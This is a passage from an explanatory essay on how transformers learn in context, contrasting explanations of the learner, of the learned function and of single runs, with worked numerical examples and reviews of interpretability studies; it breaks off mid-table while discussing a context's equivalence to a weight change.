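# Explaining a learner versus a learned function in transformer in-context learning

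## What is in-context learning, and what tools are used to explain it?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task specified in its prompt, by examples or by instructions, without any change to the model's weights. The models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. In an example from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), the prompt contains the pairs "maison → house" and "chat → cat", followed by "chien →", and the model continues with "dog". Interest in the ability dates from 2020, when Brown and colleagues demonstrated it in OpenAI's GPT-3.

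Translation is a weak test of learning, because the model met plenty of French and English in training. The two pairs may do no more than indicate which familiar task comes next. A prompt with invented labels takes away part of that help:

```
trout   → vump
sparrow → plerk
salmon  → vump
eagle   → plerk
herring →
```

To continue with "vump", the model must infer that each line pairs an animal with a label and that "vump" goes with the fish. It can use the concept of a fish it learned in training, but the link between fish and "vump" has to come from the prompt. The four lines also fit more than one rule. The labels could separate fish from birds, which would make a penguin a "plerk", or animals that swim from animals that don't, which would make it a "vump".

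*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) contrasts learning a mapping from inputs to labels with relying on semantic priors, meaning what a label such as "positive" already conveys. *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models* (2024) replaced the labels in standard few-shot tests with words like "foo" and "bar" and measured how performance changed. Models trained for the study on specially constructed data depended on the labels' meaning much less than earlier in-context learners did. The extent to which a model learns the mapping from the prompt therefore varies with its training.

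### Inside a transformer

Two kinds of number matter here. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every prompt afterwards. Activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each prompt. Every token position has a running vector of activations, the residual stream, and each layer adds two updates to it. In the simplified form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses, which leaves out normalisation steps, the layer computes

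u = h + Attention(h), then h′ = u + MLP(u),

where h is the residual stream going into the layer and h′ the stream coming out. The attention update is a sum over several attention heads. At each position a head scores that position against itself and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) then applies a nonlinear transformation at each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so in the prompt above some head, or chain of heads, has to bring "vump" from an earlier line to the last one.

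Ordinary training makes lasting changes to a network's weights. An optimiser compares the network's predictions with the right answers, works out how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. In-context learning happens within a forward pass, a single sweep through the layers, and changes only the activations, so whatever the model picked up from the prompt is lost once the prompt is gone. According to Zhao, the weights store a general procedure from pretraining, and the activations store what the current prompt supplies about the task. He adds that a prompt can pose an inference problem, in which a finite set of examples points to a hidden rule and the model applies that rule to a new case. This is a stronger claim than saying that the output depends on the input, which is true of any model and wouldn't count as learning.

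### Notation

The context c is the part of the prompt that specifies the task, and the query x is the new input the model must answer. In the animal prompt, c is the four labelled lines and x is "herring". With its weights fixed, the model computes an answer F(c, x).

Now hold c fixed and let x vary. What remains is a function of the query alone, the learned function f_c, with

f_c(x) = F(c, x).

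If the two labels are swapped throughout the context, the same weights yield a different function, which sends "herring" to "plerk" if the model has followed the examples. The learner is the map from c to f_c. A run is a single forward pass on one context and one query. An explanation can try to explain the learner, one learned function or one run, and much of the argument in later sections depends on which. The function f_c describes behaviour, and the notation doesn't imply that it exists as a separate object in the activations. Experiments are needed to find out whether some internal vector corresponds to it.

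Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, formally describe the model in the same way, as a map from a sequence of examples and a query to an answer. They point out that ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a linear function to data, also meets this description because it takes a dataset and returns predictions. But a statistician wrote down least squares, whereas the transformer's procedure is the solution to an optimisation problem over many prompts, so its designers have the weights and the behaviour but no statement of the method.

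### The standard laboratory case

Much later work builds on an experiment by Garg and colleagues, who trained a small transformer on prompts made of numbers instead of text. For each prompt, they drew a new random weight vector w and random inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, all with 20 coordinates, and computed each output as yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The prompt listed the input-output pairs in order and ended with a new input. It didn't include w, so the model had to predict the output for the last input from the pairs alone.

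The network followed the design of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, with 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 9.5 million weights. Training started from random weights and used no text. It ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts at each step, and the loss was the squared error of the model's predictions after zero examples, one example, two examples and so on. To speed up training, the researchers began with inputs that varied in only five dimensions and gradually added more. Training with 20 dimensions took about seven hours on one consumer graphics card, which partly explains why the set-up became popular.

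They then tested the model on weight vectors not used in training and reported the squared error divided by 20, which is 1 for a model that always predicts zero. Twenty noiseless examples determine a 20-dimensional linear function exactly, so least squares has an error of 0 after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Garg and colleagues checked whether the model could have stored its training functions and looked up the right one for each prompt. It was trained on 32 million weight vectors, so they calculated the error of a model that always used the stored vector closest to the true one. That error was about 0.2, more than 300 times the transformer's, because in 20 dimensions even the nearest of 32 million random vectors is far from the true one. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. Using the best stored vector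 would then give an error of about 0.5, yet the model came close to the accuracy of the original. This rules out choosing a single stored function. A network could in principle blend many stored vectors instead, but finding the blend that suits 40 examples would already be a way of fitting a linear function to data.

The same paper contains an early study of what this section calls f_c. Garg and colleagues fixed the examples, varied the query and computed the gradient of the model's output with respect to the query. For a function w·x, this gradient is w. With 20 or more examples, the model's gradient pointed almost exactly along the true w. With fewer, it pointed along the projection of w onto the span of the example inputs, which is the part of w that the examples determine. So the model matches the target under small changes to the query as well as on average.

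When all the example inputs shared one pattern of signs and the query almost certainly had another, the learner's error after 40 examples was still only 0.004, which is evidence against any explanation in which it works by finding similar examples. The learner did worse when the scale changed. Tripling the weight vector raised the error to about 0.03, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, nearly a thousand times the error at the original size. Tripling the inputs also triples the outputs, but that alone would multiply the squared error by only nine. Least squares still has no error on the larger inputs, so it would be wrong to describe the network as "a transformer that does least squares" for such inputs.

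Garg and colleagues got similar results with other function classes. They trained a new transformer for each class, and the models learned sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees in context. After 100 examples, the transformer's error on decision trees was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. Efficient algorithms for learning decision trees are not well understood in general, so the researchers suggested that reverse-engineering the trained network might yield new ones.

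All this evidence is behavioural. Low error on unfamiliar functions shows that the weights encode some fitting procedure, but several procedures could produce errors as low, including gradient descent carried out within the forward pass. Garg and colleagues also say that it remains open how far such learning occurs in models trained on text. Finding out which procedure a network runs requires examining its internal computations.

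### Four tools for looking inside

Interpretability researchers have a small set of standard methods for this, and four of them recur throughout the literature on in-context learning.

In **probing**, a researcher trains a simple, often linear, classifier on the model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the current context assigns "vump" to fish or to birds. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry the information, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this does not show that the model uses it.

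**Ablation** tests whether the model uses a component to produce a behaviour. The researcher sets the output of an attention head, an MLP layer or some smaller part to zero, or to its average value, and measures how much the behaviour degrades.

**Activation patching** copies an internal activation from one run into another. For example, we can run the model on a version of the animal prompt with the two labels swapped, and at some layer overwrite the residual stream at the last position with its value from the original run. If the answer for "herring" changes from "plerk" back to "vump", that activation carried what the model had inferred from the original context, or at least the resulting answer.

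**Steering** adds a fixed vector to the residual stream during a run to push the output in a chosen direction. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual method, which computes the vector as the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions.

Causal claims rely mostly on patching, so its limits matter. Zhao scores a patch by the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes, where 1 means full recovery of the original behaviour and 0 means no effect. An activation with a high score may not be the only cause, and one with a low score may still matter because the network may contain a second pathway that does the same job. Results also depend on which pair of prompts the researcher compares and how they measure the output. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's caution that a patching result is evidence of a causal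 contribution under one set-up, not a complete explanation of the model's algorithm.

### In-context learning as a black box

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) put in-context learning first in a list of 18 open problems for the safety of language models and called it a black box. They were concerned because developers use prompts to direct a model's behaviour and to build agents, and attackers use them to get around safeguards. Without knowing how a context changes what a model does, nobody can say with much confidence what a deployed model will do in a new context. It might acquire a dangerous capability from the prompt that it did not show in testing.

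Anwar and colleagues found two rival theories. One holds that in-context learning is pattern-matching, in which the model learns heuristics closely tied to its training data and the prompt selects among them. In different versions of this theory, the model infers a hidden topic, recognises a task, or retrieves a template circuit (a set of components that together carry out a behaviour) and fills it with tokens from the prompt. Anwar and colleagues judged all of these explanations to be partial. These explanations cover learning from demonstrations, but models also learn in context from other kinds of feedback, such as interactive feedback. They do not account for prompts that teach several tasks together or in sequence, or for the learning of new tasks. Some also assume that text is generated by a much simpler process than real language is.

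The rival theory is mesa-optimization, the idea that training produces a network that itself runs an optimisation algorithm, with its own objective, on the data in the prompt. The evidence for it came mostly from controlled settings, such as the linear functions above. It showed that transformers can learn this way, but left open whether training on text leads them to. Anwar and colleagues noted that even for linear regression, published studies had conflicting findings about which algorithm the trained transformer implements.

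Researchers also did not know which functions a fixed model can compute through prompting alone. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof by Petrov and colleagues that a relatively small transformer can, given the right prompt, approximate any continuous function without storing functions in its weights. If real models could do this, no amount of safety training could prevent every harmful behaviour. However, the proof requires hand-built weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it is unclear how far it applies to deployed models.

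Anwar and colleagues thought the interpretability tools were too hard to scale and too narrow to yield a general account of in-context learning in a large model. They recommended case studies instead, in which the researcher restricts the prompt's form and the kind of task, then looks for the components that matter. A few such studies already existed. Todd and colleagues had found a small number of attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Halawi and colleagues had used prompts with wrong labels and found heads in late layers that copy the false information forward.

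## How does explaining a learner differ from explaining a function it has learned?

A case study of the animal prompt could explain a run, the learned function f_c, or the learner. Explaining the run means showing why the model answered "vump" when the query was "herring". Explaining f_c means showing how the model sorts any animal that follows those four labelled lines. Explaining the learner means showing how the model gets from any set of labelled lines to a way of sorting.

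Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers have to decide what they want to explain before they can tell whether they have found its mechanism. They also doubt that a network has one correct breakdown into parts, since the most useful breakdown depends on the researcher's purpose. All three targets are legitimate on that view, but evidence about one can look like evidence about another.

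### What each target asks

The narrowest question is what produced a single answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a method that needs only one forward pass. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer's score and finds the tokens their attention heads read from. For each of these links, it splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, ranks these contributions by their effect on the attention weight, and removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed contributions as the cause of the link, then continues the search from the components that supplied them.

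They applied this mainly to a task called indirect object identification, in which a model given "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" should continue with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, the average trace contained 85 components and 154 connections. The traces clustered by sentence form. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended heavily on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M, another small language model, on finer details of wording. Attention heads in different clusters received different signals for picking out the right name. A complete account of one run may therefore fail for a sentence that poses the same problem in different words.

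*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for one group of sentence templates overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the circuits for another group. Many earlier studies averaged over prompts on the assumption that a model has one circuit per task. If it has several, the averaged circuit may not match the one the model uses on any given prompt.

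A researcher can explain a learned function by holding the context fixed and varying the query, as Garg and colleagues did. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues collected a model's answers to many queries after the same context and fitted a linear function to them. The fitted weights summarise what the model has learned from that context. They don't show how the context led to those weights, or what the model would have learned from a different context.

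Explaining the learner requires varying the context as well as the query. To compare two learning algorithms, Akyürek and colleagues average the squared difference between their predictions over many datasets and queries. They also chose regression problems in which several valid learning rules give different predictions for new inputs, so that the rules could be told apart. Even a very good match between the model and an algorithm over many contexts doesn't show which function the model learns in a particular context or how it arrives at a given answer.

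### Two learners that agree on one context

A small example shows how far apart these targets can be. Suppose that two learners each read a context of number pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then answer queries with a function of the form y = wx. Both of them judge a slope w by half the summed squared error,

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One learner uses least squares and picks the slope that minimizes L, which is w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². The other learner starts from w = 0 and takes one gradient descent step with step size 0.2. The derivative of L at w = 0 is −Σxᵢyᵢ, so this learner's slope is w = 0.2 × Σxᵢyᵢ.

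| | Context A: (1, 2), (2, 4) | Context B: (1, 2), (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Σxᵢyᵢ | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 18 = 20 |
| Σxᵢ² | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Least-squares slope | 10 / 5 = 2 | 20 / 10 = 2 |
| Gradient-step slope | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Least-squares answer at x = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient-step answer at x = 3 | 6 | 12 |

After context A, both learners double every query, but after context B, their outputs differ for every query except zero. A complete account of one learned function, including its output for every possible x, therefore doesn't determine which learner produced it.

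Explaining more learned functions doesn't necessarily identify the learner. The two learners give the same slope whenever Σxᵢ² is 5, whatever the labels are, because dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 0.2. For instance, both give a slope of 1 for the context (1, 3), (2, 1). A researcher could keep the inputs at 1 and 2, try every possible pair of labels, explain each resulting function correctly, and still not know which learner produced them.

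Something similar can happen in realistic problems. When inputs have many dimensions, a matrix replaces Σxᵢ². If the input coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and the n examples greatly outnumber the dimensions, that matrix is close to n times the identity. One gradient step of size 1/n then gives nearly the same weights as least squares. The average that Akyürek and colleagues use would be small on such data, and we could infer little from it about contexts with fewer examples or larger inputs.

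Looking inside the network while it reads context A isn't enough either. Suppose the researcher finds one activation equal to 10 and a later one equal to 2. Both learners could produce these values. The learners differ in whether the factor of one fifth is a constant stored in the weights or a number the network calculates from the inputs. To find out which it is, the researcher has to trace the factor back to its source or intervene on the inputs that would determine it.

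### From the learner back to the function

Explaining a learner also doesn't tell us which function it will learn from a particular context. If we know only that a learner uses least squares, we know it will answer queries with a linear function, but we still have to calculate the slope from the context. That takes a few seconds in this example, but for a language model given a long prompt, we would have to trace the learner's computation through all the tokens that matter.

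Working out the slope on paper still only predicts f_c. It doesn't show how the network computes it. According to Zhao, the prediction after one gradient step from zero is a sum over the examples, in which each label counts in proportion to the product of its input and the query. For context A and a query of 3, this gives

0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

The calculation never uses the slope. One network might compute the slope of 2 first and then multiply it by the query, while another might compute the weighted sum of labels directly. Judged by their behaviour, both would have the same learner and the same learned function, but a search for an activation that represents the slope would succeed only in the first.

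Ordinary machine learning has long had this problem. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, notes that we know how the learning algorithm for a deep neural network works, and sometimes have formal guarantees about it, but don't know how the trained network classifies an image. In-context learning adds a stage because the result of training is itself a learner.

### Removing transistors from a game console

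Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari Video Game System used a virtually identical version. Another team had reconstructed the chip's wiring from images, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors in the study. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip.

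One of their experiments copied the lesion studies in which neuroscientists destroy part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one, while 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

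Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that some of the 186 transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors make up simple units such as adders, which are not specific to any game. One transistor might matter only to Donkey Kong because, of the three games, only Donkey Kong needs a certain operation while it starts up. A fourth game could need it too, so the result is unlikely to generalise.

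Engineers instead explain the chip by the cycle it repeats. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, changes a stored value or sends values through the arithmetic unit, and moves on to the next instruction. Together with a game's code, this cycle accounts for everything the chip does in that game, and it would do so for games that Jonas and Kording never ran. No list of indispensable transistors describes the cycle, and recording the chip's activity didn't reveal it either. As can happen with probing, some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel even though they had no direct role in setting it.

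A prompted model's weights are fixed, like the chip, and its behavior depends on the context, which corresponds to the game's code. If ablating an attention head ruins the animal task but leaves other tasks intact, the head may not have anything to do with animals. It might copy labels from earlier lines, and the other tasks might not have required copying.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a comparable experiment on five language models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more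 than ablating another task's circuit with one method of estimating effects, and by 5.4 points more with another. The circuits largely shared the same MLP blocks, so most of the components in them resembled the 1,560 transistors that every game needs.

Attention heads and MLP blocks were too coarse to isolate a task, but when Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons, ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's. However, the neurons varied so much between examples that the common set covered only about 4% of those selected for a typical example, so single neurons were too fine to describe the task in general. The circuits also depended on the estimation method. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than a single method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

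A model may use the same components for many prompts but pass different information between them. This would reconcile the high overlap between examples in heads and MLP blocks with the finding that different templates trigger different circuits. Franco and colleagues found this pattern when they tested indirect object identification in several languages. The same components recurred, but the signals between them were often specific to the language.

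The analogy between chip and model fails in some important ways. The chip directly executes the instructions in a game's code, whereas the model has to infer a rule from four labelled lines, and nothing in the chip's cycle of reading and executing instructions corresponds to that inference. A prompt that spells out the task is closer to a program, though the model still has to interpret it. Another difference is that engineers built the chip out of adders and registers, and Jonas and Kording could check every result against the plans. Training doesn't guarantee that a transformer has parts as tidy as these, and there are no plans to check results against.

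Researchers who study in-context learning have one big advantage over neuroscientists, which is that they can control exactly what the system they study is given to process. Jonas and Kording write that lesions would be far more informative if they could control the exact code the processor was running, for example by making it repeat the same operation at every step. They used only three games because neuroscientists lack this kind of control over animals. With a prompted model, researchers can write the context themselves and change a single example while leaving the rest alone, so they aren't limited to a few fixed tasks.

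### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge of a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. In one of her examples, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon. Nobody could find such an error by examining only the algorithm or the code.

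Run transparency corresponds directly to explaining a run. The other two kinds apply both to the learner and to the learned function, since we can ask of each what it computes and how the network computes it. Creel allows for this. She notes that a machine-learning system contains an algorithm that guides the learning and another that results from it, that functional transparency covers both, and that users of her scheme may want finer divisions. For the number example, the divisions look like this:

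| Target | Functional transparency | Structural transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Whether it uses least squares or one gradient step | How heads and MLP layers carry out that procedure on any context in a stated range |
| Learned function after context A | "Double the query" | How the same components turn a query into its double while context A stays fixed |

Creel discusses LIME, a program that explains a single decision of a classifier by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. For a medical system, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu. Creel accepts this as a type of functional transparency, even though the classifier never builds such a linear model. The linear weights that Akyürek and colleagues fitted to a transformer's answers are the same kind of explanation. They can describe f_c accurately whether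 or not the network represents them, so an accurate fit does not show that it does.

Labels for learners need similar care. Creel explains that programmers add local fixes to climate models that make the models work but have no theoretical justification, and that these fixes can change which algorithm the program carries out. A trained transformer may have learned similar fixes. Garg and colleagues' model had trouble with larger inputs, which is a reason to suspect that it did.

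Creel argues that no kind of transparency guarantees another. A researcher who has a transformer's weights can calculate every activation in a run and still be unable to identify the procedure it follows. Comparing the model's answers across many contexts might reveal that procedure, but not which heads carry it out.

Creel's argument also bears on whether we could explain a learner by collecting explanations of its runs. By some definitions, a system is transparent if a person can step through the calculation from an input to its output. Creel objects that a program could then qualify because one path is easy to follow, such as when an input immediately triggers an error message. Requiring people to follow every path wouldn't work, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. They need to know the program's parts and how they interact, which tells them how it will treat inputs that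 nobody has traced. For a learner, those inputs include new contexts. Tracing a thousand queries after context A would show how the model doubles numbers, but it would give no reason to expect 12 rather than 6 for the query 3 after context B.

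## Is a learner anything more than a function with a longer input?

A sceptic could accept the distinction between a learner and a learned function and still deny that a transformer contains a learner. The network computes one fixed function, F(c, x), of a single sequence of tokens, which we divide into a context c and a query x. We could split any function of two inputs in this way. Fixing the first number in an addition at 3 gives the function "add three", and fixing it at 5 gives "add five", but nobody would say that addition learns from its first number. On this deflationary view, learning from a prompt is just conditioning on earlier input, which every language model does, and an explanation of F would leave nothing more to explain.

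### Slot machines and frozen weights

Much of the support for this view comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing how often each one pays. Suppose there are two machines, one that pays 80% of the time and one that pays 20%. A strategy that ignores earlier results wins only half the time on average, so any training method that finds a good strategy will find one that depends on earlier results.

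Researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, on problems of this kind. The network kept adapting after they froze its weights, and they described this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. The deflationary response is that this was to be expected, because training favours whatever strategy gets the most reward and the best strategy depends on history. A well-trained network will therefore look as if it is learning. On this view, the behaviour is almost no evidence about what happens inside the network.

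Two players can behave identically and have very different internals. In the example, a win on machine A and a loss on machine B are equally good evidence that A is the better machine, since each is four times as likely if A is better than if B is. A player therefore needs only a running count that goes up by one after either of those results and down by one after a loss on A or a win on B. The best strategy is to play A when the count is positive and B when it is negative. A lookup table with a move for every possible history could play exactly the same way. Each pull has four possible records (which machine, and whether it paid), so a table for histories of ten pulls would need 4¹⁰ entries, just over a million. We can't tell the two players apart by watching them play until the history is longer than the table covers.

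One reply to the deflationary argument is that training over many tasks tends to produce something closer to the counter. *Meta-learned models of cognition* builds on the finding that such training can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, which update on evidence according to probability theory. The counter updates this way because its value determines the odds that A is the better machine (a count of 2 means 16 to 1). The DeepMind researchers also found units in their network that seemed to encode estimates of value. This is the right kind of evidence, though it has the usual limits of probing.

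Another reply is that the bandit result is unsurprising, but that conditioning on history could involve either locating a task or learning one. A system locates a task if it can already handle every environment it will meet and only has to identify which one it is in, and it learns a task if it acquires a new ability from its input. The player in the example only locates a task, because there are just two possible environments. The difference matters for safety when developers rely on a model's inability to do something, since a model that learns tasks could gain the ability from a prompt. But a model that only locates tasks could also surprise developers if they had misjudged the range of tasks it can handle.

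### Folding in the training

The deflationary argument can also be applied to training. Training takes a prior (the architecture and the distribution of starting weights) and some data, and returns weights. Running the model takes those weights and an input, and returns an output. Together, the two steps form a single function of prior, data and input, in which training data and prompt are both just evidence. A model trained only on texts that begin "Once upon a time" should behave much like one trained on the internet and then prompted with those words. If the second model writes better stories, that may be because it had more data or more computation.

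This argument proves too much, because if being part of a fixed function ruled out learning, neither gradient descent nor any other program would learn. The sceptic can reply that learning only ever meant dependence on data, but then a prompted transformer learns in the same sense as a network in training. In both cases, the combined function specifies which outputs go with which inputs, and the two bandit players show how much this leaves unspecified.

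Calling a network a learner is a more substantive claim if it means that the network reuses one procedure across contexts, that the context affects the answer through a task state (an internal quantity that summarises the context), and that the procedure handles tasks absent from training. The lookup table fails these tests because it treats every history as a separate case and has no output for histories it doesn't list. Addition would pass them, but only because its first number directly specifies the task. We therefore also need Zhao's condition that the network must infer a rule from the context.

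### Two learners trained on Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) provides a good test of these criteria because its training set-up produced two kinds of learner. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues drew a fixed set of chains for training, then tested the networks on sequences from those chains and from new ones.

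A simplified example shows the two methods the networks learned. Suppose that state A leads to B or C, both of which lead back to A, and that the context is A B A C A B A. One method counts what followed A earlier in the sequence. B followed twice and C once, so this method gives B a probability of 2/3. The other method uses memorised training chains, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the sequence. If the network has memorised one chain in which A leads to B 90% of the time and another in which it does so 10% of the time, the context is nine times as likely under the first. This method therefore gives B a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

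When the sequence comes from the first stored chain, the memorising method is closer to the truth than the matching method after only three transitions. On a new chain in which B and C are equally likely, the memorising method's prediction usually ends up near 0.9 or 0.1, while the matching method's approaches the correct 0.5. This is because a long sequence usually contains a few more Bs than Cs, or the reverse, and a surplus of three Bs already favours the first stored chain by 729 to 1.

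In both kinds of network, the first attention layer gives each position information about the previous state. In the memorising network, the second attention layer then averages the encoded pairs of neighbouring states over the whole sequence, and the final MLP layer combines this average with the current state to predict the next one. When Gibson and colleagues copied the average from a run on one chain's sequence into a run on another's, the network predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities, so the average is a task state. The matching network has an induction head instead of this average. Its second attention layer finds the earlier positions that came right after the current state and reads off the states there.

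Both networks reuse one procedure for all sequences. The researchers traced each procedure by cutting connections one at a time, and networks restricted to slightly altered versions of the traced circuits kept much of their performance. In language models, reuse can be a matter of degree, as Franco and colleagues' circuits showed. The two networks differ on the other two criteria. The matching network handles new chains without a task state that can be patched, while the memorising network has such a state but fails on new chains. A patchable task state is therefore a misleading sign of real learning when comparing these two networks. Gibson and colleagues also show with a simplified model that, in some other architectures, encoding and averaging pairs can generalise to new chains.

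In the experiment, which method emerged depended on the number of training chains, with a threshold at about 94. When the researchers trained 64 networks on 94 chains from different random starts, some developed an induction head early and others still had none after 50,000 steps. All 64 had the same training problem, so knowing what behaviour the training favoured wouldn't have told us which procedure a particular network had acquired. The experiment supports the sceptic on that point, but it also means there is more to explain about a network than the fact that it conditions on its context.

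### How new is a new task?

The third criterion needs a standard for what counts as new. *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (2026) tests for true in-context learning with classes of input that never appeared in training. Each new class appears once in the context with a label, so the system can't succeed by recalling an association it stored earlier. Garg and colleagues present their evidence against lookup for the same purpose. However, the chemical paper's new classes come from the same probability distribution as its training classes, and a system can learn a lot about a distribution without storing individual cases.

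Whether a system locates a task or learns it therefore depends partly on how we describe the task family. Garg and colleagues tested their transformer on weight vectors that weren't in its training data, so we could say that it learns them. We could equally say that it locates a point in the 20-dimensional space it was trained on, because all its training functions were linear. The matching network works on unfamiliar chains, but it would miss a pattern in which the next state depends on the previous two, because it searches only for the current state.

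The two networks still differ in what their weights must contain. A chain with ten states has 90 independent transition probabilities, and the memorising network has to encode them for every training chain. Gibson and colleagues estimate that their network can no longer do this beyond roughly 7,000 chains, or about 630,000 probabilities. The matching network doesn't have to store any chain's probabilities. Between the two thresholds, networks first learned to match and then, with more training, shifted to memorising.

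### Learners without a task state

A network that compares the query directly with the examples is the hard case for the structural reply. One common version, kernel regression, predicts a weighted average of the example labels, with larger weights for examples more similar to the query:

f_c(x) = Σ K(xᵢ, x) yᵢ / Σ K(xᵢ, x),

where K measures similarity. Nothing in this calculation represents the rule behind the examples. After context A from the earlier number example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), such a learner can't answer 6 to the query 3 if its weights are positive, because an average of 2 and 4 can't exceed 4.

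*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers would generalise better if they had to infer the rule first, by training two kinds of transformer from scratch. In the ordinary kind, the query could attend to the examples. In the other, one network compressed the examples into a short vector and a second network answered the query from that vector alone, so the design guaranteed a task state. The tasks included regression, classification, visual puzzles from IQ tests and predicting the effects of switching off genes.

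The forced task state brought no consistent benefit. In the regression and classification tests, the researchers drew queries from a distribution three times as wide as in training. Both kinds of model did much worse on the regression queries, though the ordinary transformer lost slightly less accuracy. In most tasks, a linear probe could read the true parameters from the short vector, so the vector wasn't the problem. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the correct formula, performance on unfamiliar queries improved greatly in most tasks. The models had inferred the right rule but hadn't learned to apply it properly outside the training range. To explain the learned function in such a model, we would have to explain both what the task state contains and how the model uses it.

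The design did make the models easier to interpret. The researchers could change the short vector and get the answers that a different rule would have produced. They searched the ordinary transformer for activations they could change to the same effect and found none. The search may have missed some, since the information could be spread over many layers and positions. But the result is what we would expect from a learner that compares the query with the examples. The matching network of 2026 is one such learner whose mechanism is known.

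A method can compare examples directly without averaging their labels. The sum of labels weighted by the products of inputs doesn't compute a slope either, but it extrapolates correctly after context A, where it gave 6 for the query 3. A learner can therefore apply one inferential procedure to new tasks without having a task state.

In a language model where each position sees only earlier ones, the activations at the context's positions don't depend on a later query, and the context can affect the answer only through them. But the full set of these activations doesn't rescue the criterion. It grows with the context and needn't summarise anything, so replacing all of it is little different from replacing the prompt. If a network has nothing more compact than this, the sceptic is right that the learned function f_c is just F with its first input filled in. The learner is still a real procedure,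 but we can't explain it by separately describing how the context sets a state and how the network uses that state to answer queries.

### Can a context be a change of weights?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as a certain change to the weights of its MLP layer. This seems to offer a way to find f_c in every transformer, because a natural interpretation is that the prompt produces a new network whose altered weights are the learned function.

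The proof is short. In the simplest version, which leaves out the connections that skip around a layer, let a be the attention output at the query's position without the context, and a′ the output with it. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. We want a change ΔW that makes the block without the context compute what it would have computed with it, so that (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. One solution is

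ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

because multiplying it by a gives W(a′ − a). It has rank one, meaning that it changes W's response in only one input direction, and it is the smallest change that works. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to full stacks of blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

The change depends on the query, however, because a and a′ do. Take W = (2, 1) and two queries after the same context:

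| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output without context, a | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Attention output with context, a′ | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |
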